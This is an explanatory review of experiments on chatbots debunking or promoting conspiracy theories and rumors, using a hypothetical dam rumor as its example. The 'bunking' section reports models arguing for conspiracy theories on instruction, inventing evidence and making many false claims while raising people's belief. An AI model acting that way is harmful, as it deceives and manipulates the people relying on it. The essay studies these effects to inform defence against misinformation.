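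*Science*, which published the paper, later warned readers about problems with its data. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan) reports that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told Retraction Watch that their findings still stood after a reanalysis (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The corrected archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), lists 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The percentages for the separate experiments come from the original paper, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

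Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the evaluated GPT-4 Turbo claims true and the rest misleading. However, the model drew on its training data, which covers famous conspiracy theories at length. It would have had nothing comparable for a rumor that began after its knowledge cutoff.

### Facts or rapport

The experiment did not establish why the conversations worked. Participants may have responded to the facts, to a patient listener, or to a machine that seemed impartial.

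*Just the facts* describes a follow-up in which 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 in conversations that differed in eight ways, and belief fell in most of the versions. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that in one follow-up, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's "rational, evidence-focused approach". These self-reports are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because people may not know what changed their minds and may credit the evidence because that answer is flattering.

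It doesn't seem to matter much whether people know they are talking to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people on this question, and Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that beliefs changed whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person. In the 2024 experiments, however, people with more trust in generative AI changed their beliefs more, so a general distrust of AI may still limit how much a chatbot can change beliefs.

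Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. In some conversations, the AI tailored its information to the person's claim, and in others it tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both approaches reduced confidence in the claim compared with an unrelated conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Their effects did not differ significantly.

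This is good evidence that giving reasons in a conversation works better than just saying "that's false". It doesn't show that tailoring helps, since the conversations also contained far more information than the bare statement. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to give another group the same amount of evidence in a standard article.

Factual conversations can also weaken beliefs tied to prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in these theories among 1,224 Americans who believed them. Participants who disliked Jews at the start also came to view them more favorably.

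Models may handle sympathy less well than facts. *Debunking with Dialogue* (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral answered conspiracy theorists when told to use strategies from psychology. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, and the models acknowledged fear too much. The study assessed the replies, not their effect on readers. Still, someone worried about Tarnley Dam might take repeated sympathy for their fear as a sign that the danger is real.

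### While the news is still coming in

The experiment that most closely matches a rumor took place in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The 2025 version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that 789 Americans took part. Some had a five-turn conversation with a model that tried to reduce their belief in these theories. Others discussed an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet about the shooting.

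The conversation reduced belief relative to these comparison groups, with a standardized effect (d) of 0.38. If belief in both groups follows a bell curve, a random person from the conversation group would believe the theory less than a random person from the comparison groups about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the conversation had no effect. The effects in the 2024 experiments were 1.15 and 0.79, which correspond to 79 and 71 percent. The comparison with the 2024 experiments is rough, partly because the fact sheet may itself have lowered belief.

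A smaller effect makes sense when few facts are available. An analysis of the conversations suggested that the model worked partly by encouraging critical thinking and caution about what anyone could know yet, as well as by rebutting claims. That advice is still useful when there are no facts to support a rebuttal.

The 2025 version also reports a follow-up two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life. People who had taken part in the conversation were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. If that is right, the conversation also worked as a prebunk. But the August 2026 version differs in its sample and its claims about the follow-up, so the result is uncertain.

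The newer version also covers the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Its fact sheet gave the time and place of the shooting, cited the FBI director for an account of a note by the suspect, and stated that authorities had not revealed details of a motive. A chatbot could present an unfolding event in the same way, by citing a source for each claim and stating the main thing that is still unknown.

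Even these experiments differ from an open rumor, because the researchers had already decided that belief should go down and instructed the model to lower it. Nobody could responsibly have given a model that instruction about Tarnley Dam at 11 a.m., while the rumor was still open.

### A wrong verdict, or an unsure one

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumor get a short verdict, not a long argument. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people true and false political headlines, some with such a verdict from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks by humans did.

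Two harmful effects did not show up in the average. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

The second effect can be sensible, even though it looks like a mistake. Suppose a chatbot labels 90 of 100 false headlines "false" and the other 10 "unsure", and also labels 60 of 100 true headlines "unsure". An "unsure" verdict is then six times as likely for a true headline as for a false one. Someone who thought a headline was 50 percent likely to be true should raise that to 60/70, or about 86 percent, after seeing the verdict. The participants did not know ChatGPT's error rates, but they may have assumed that it would have labeled a false story "false".

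Users may make the same assumption about a new rumor, where it would be wrong. An hour after the first post about Tarnley Dam, a chatbot that has found no reports can't confirm or rule out the rumor because nobody has inspected the wall. If it says only "unconfirmed", a user might take that to mean "they couldn't disprove it". Saying that nobody has inspected the wall yet should make that reading less likely, though the headline experiment did not test such wording.

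### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

A method that persuades people with evidence may work just as well for a false claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for it, which the researchers call "bunking", or against it. An automated fact check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

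In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory started near 55 on the 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it, but the difference between the sizes of these effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. Its safeguards made almost no difference, since it argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

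Although the averages don't show it, the truth had an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

Participants in the first two experiments also liked the misleading model better. They found its arguments stronger, its information newer and its manner more collaborative. That may be because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to contradict them. But the paper reports higher ratings for the debunking model when it pools all four experiments, so the preference for the misleading model is less certain than the changes in belief.

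In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four of the most advanced models of the time with their normal safeguards. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 41% |
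| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations despite its instructions, and belief fell. The other three models raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against one. Claude made the fewest false claims of those three but had the largest average effect when arguing for a theory. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on how many false claims a model makes.

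### Only true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, it raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. When it argued against one, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, down from 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearly false statements fell from 23 to 6 percent of the checkable claims it made in support of the theories.

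The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as told. It often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. The average for the remaining conversations must then have been a rise of about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4)/0.852 = 7.8 points.

The instruction weakened the effect by 7.4 points. By a rough calculation, about 4 of those points came from less persuasive arguments and about 3 from conversations in which the model did not comply. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to noncompliance, but by this estimate it accounts for a little less than half.

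The 7.8 points that remained came mostly from accurate statements. A model's answer can put selected, suggestive facts side by side without their context, much as people combine two true posts and reach a false conclusion. For example, an answer could include the facts that Tarnley Dam cracked in 2019, that the water is brown today and that the operator hasn't commented. A fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find no errors.

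A model can follow an instruction to be accurate only if it can tell which claims are accurate. GPT-4o evidently could for well-known conspiracy theories, but this would be harder for a rumor that has not been confirmed or debunked.

### Undoing the damage

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell below its starting level. One person began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

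Correcting a rumor spread by people seldom undoes its whole effect. The corrections in this experiment probably worked better because they came immediately and discredited the source of the false claims. Outside the experiment, a chatbot that misleads someone usually won't admit it or correct the claims in a second conversation. The experiment therefore shows that new beliefs of this kind can be corrected, but not that they usually are.

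### What people would post

People who believe a rumor don't always pass it on. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it.

After the models argued against the theories, the share of people willing to post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theories had much weaker effects. The share willing to post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

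So a model could make people privately believe a theory more without making them much more willing to repeat it. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false because it could hurt their reputation. That fits Rosnow's view that people hesitate to pass on a serious claim they doubt. The difference appeared even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Perhaps the conversation reminded them that somebody could object.

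No one published anything, for ethical reasons, and a promise not to share is easier to keep in a survey than in an argument with friends. The conversations were also private. On the social network X, users can ask Grok to check somebody's post in a public reply, which may embarrass the poster and which bystanders also read. A private conversation with a willing participant is little evidence of how the poster or bystanders would react.

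### A chatty manner

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information in a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

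Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to write warmly raised their error rates, especially when users were sad. If a chatty manner also makes users less suspicious, people using a warm chatbot could get more wrong answers and believe more of them. The two experiments measured different things, however, so their results can't simply be multiplied.

In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) studied American adults who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Participants tended to report higher credibility when ChatGPT's replies were more positive in tone and richer in content, but their own views, age and experience with ChatGPT mattered more. Wang did not assign people to different tones, so how a person asked could have affected both the reply and the rating.

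Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make users more careful. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others got a button to check whether evidence supported the reply, which some had to press before continuing and others could skip. The remaining people had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, so the warning alone did not help. Nearly half of those who could skip the button pressed it.

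Selection could explain part of this, since people who already doubt a reply are more likely to check it. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to press it, so the cleanest test would compare that whole group with the people who had no button. A button would also help less with an open rumor, because the check could report only that no evidence had turned up yet, which the chatbot should already have said.

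### "85 percent confident"

Many designers propose labels that show how confident a chatbot is or where its answer came from. In *When Should I Trust This*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or nothing extra.

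The labels had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low-confidence label. Source icons seemed to do slightly better than confidence percentages, but the difference could be due to chance.

However, people weren't much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Those who saw a confidence label rated correct answers 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference about as large as the label's own effect on ratings. The label raised ratings of correct and incorrect answers by about the same amount. One incorrect answer gave drug doses of up to 7,400 milligrams a day, about three times the highest dose in the correct answer.

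Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. This is reassuring for questions that users can soon check. Someone who asks about a rumor may wait days for the truth or never learn it, so the first impression matters more.

People also lost more trust in the chatbot after the answer was revealed if it had misleadingly displayed high confidence. One interviewee said that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

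Another problem with percentages is that people in the interviews interpreted them differently. Some took "85 percent" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. If a chatbot told that person it was "85 percent confident" that nobody had confirmed the Tarnley Dam rumor, they might conclude that it had verified the dam was safe.

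### Comparing the styles

Many of these experiments compared a correction only with no correction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, for example, compared their tailored conversations with a chat about something else, so they couldn't tell whether one good paragraph would have worked as well. The table lists the comparisons that are more informative about style.

| Style | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
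| Tailored conversation | Bare statement that the claim is wrong | Conversation reduced belief more |
| Tailored conversation | Unrelated chat or a fact sheet | Conversation reduced belief more |
| Arguments tailored to facts | Arguments tailored to values | No significant difference |
| More conversational tone | Less conversational tone | False answers seemed more credible |
| High-confidence label | Low-confidence label | Right and wrong answers seemed slightly more accurate |
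| "Unsure" about a false headline | No AI verdict | Belief in the headline rose |

The second comparison combines two groups. Anyone who wants to use a chatbot to correct thousands of people efficiently would need to know how much a conversation adds to the fact sheet, because the sheet takes a minute to read and everyone can use the same one.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of offering an alternative explanation, the style of correction that worked best in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on the senator who resigned. The chatbots probably gave many such explanations. For example, a model arguing with someone who believes aircraft spray chemicals will usually explain that the trails are condensed water. But the researchers varied whole conversations, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown.

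An explanation is also the riskiest thing to ask for before the facts are known, because an invented one may persuade people too. A model told to calm people down about Tarnley Dam might tell them at 11 a.m., without a source, that heavy rain had stirred up the mud. If the model has no source for an innocent explanation, it should either leave it out or call it a guess.
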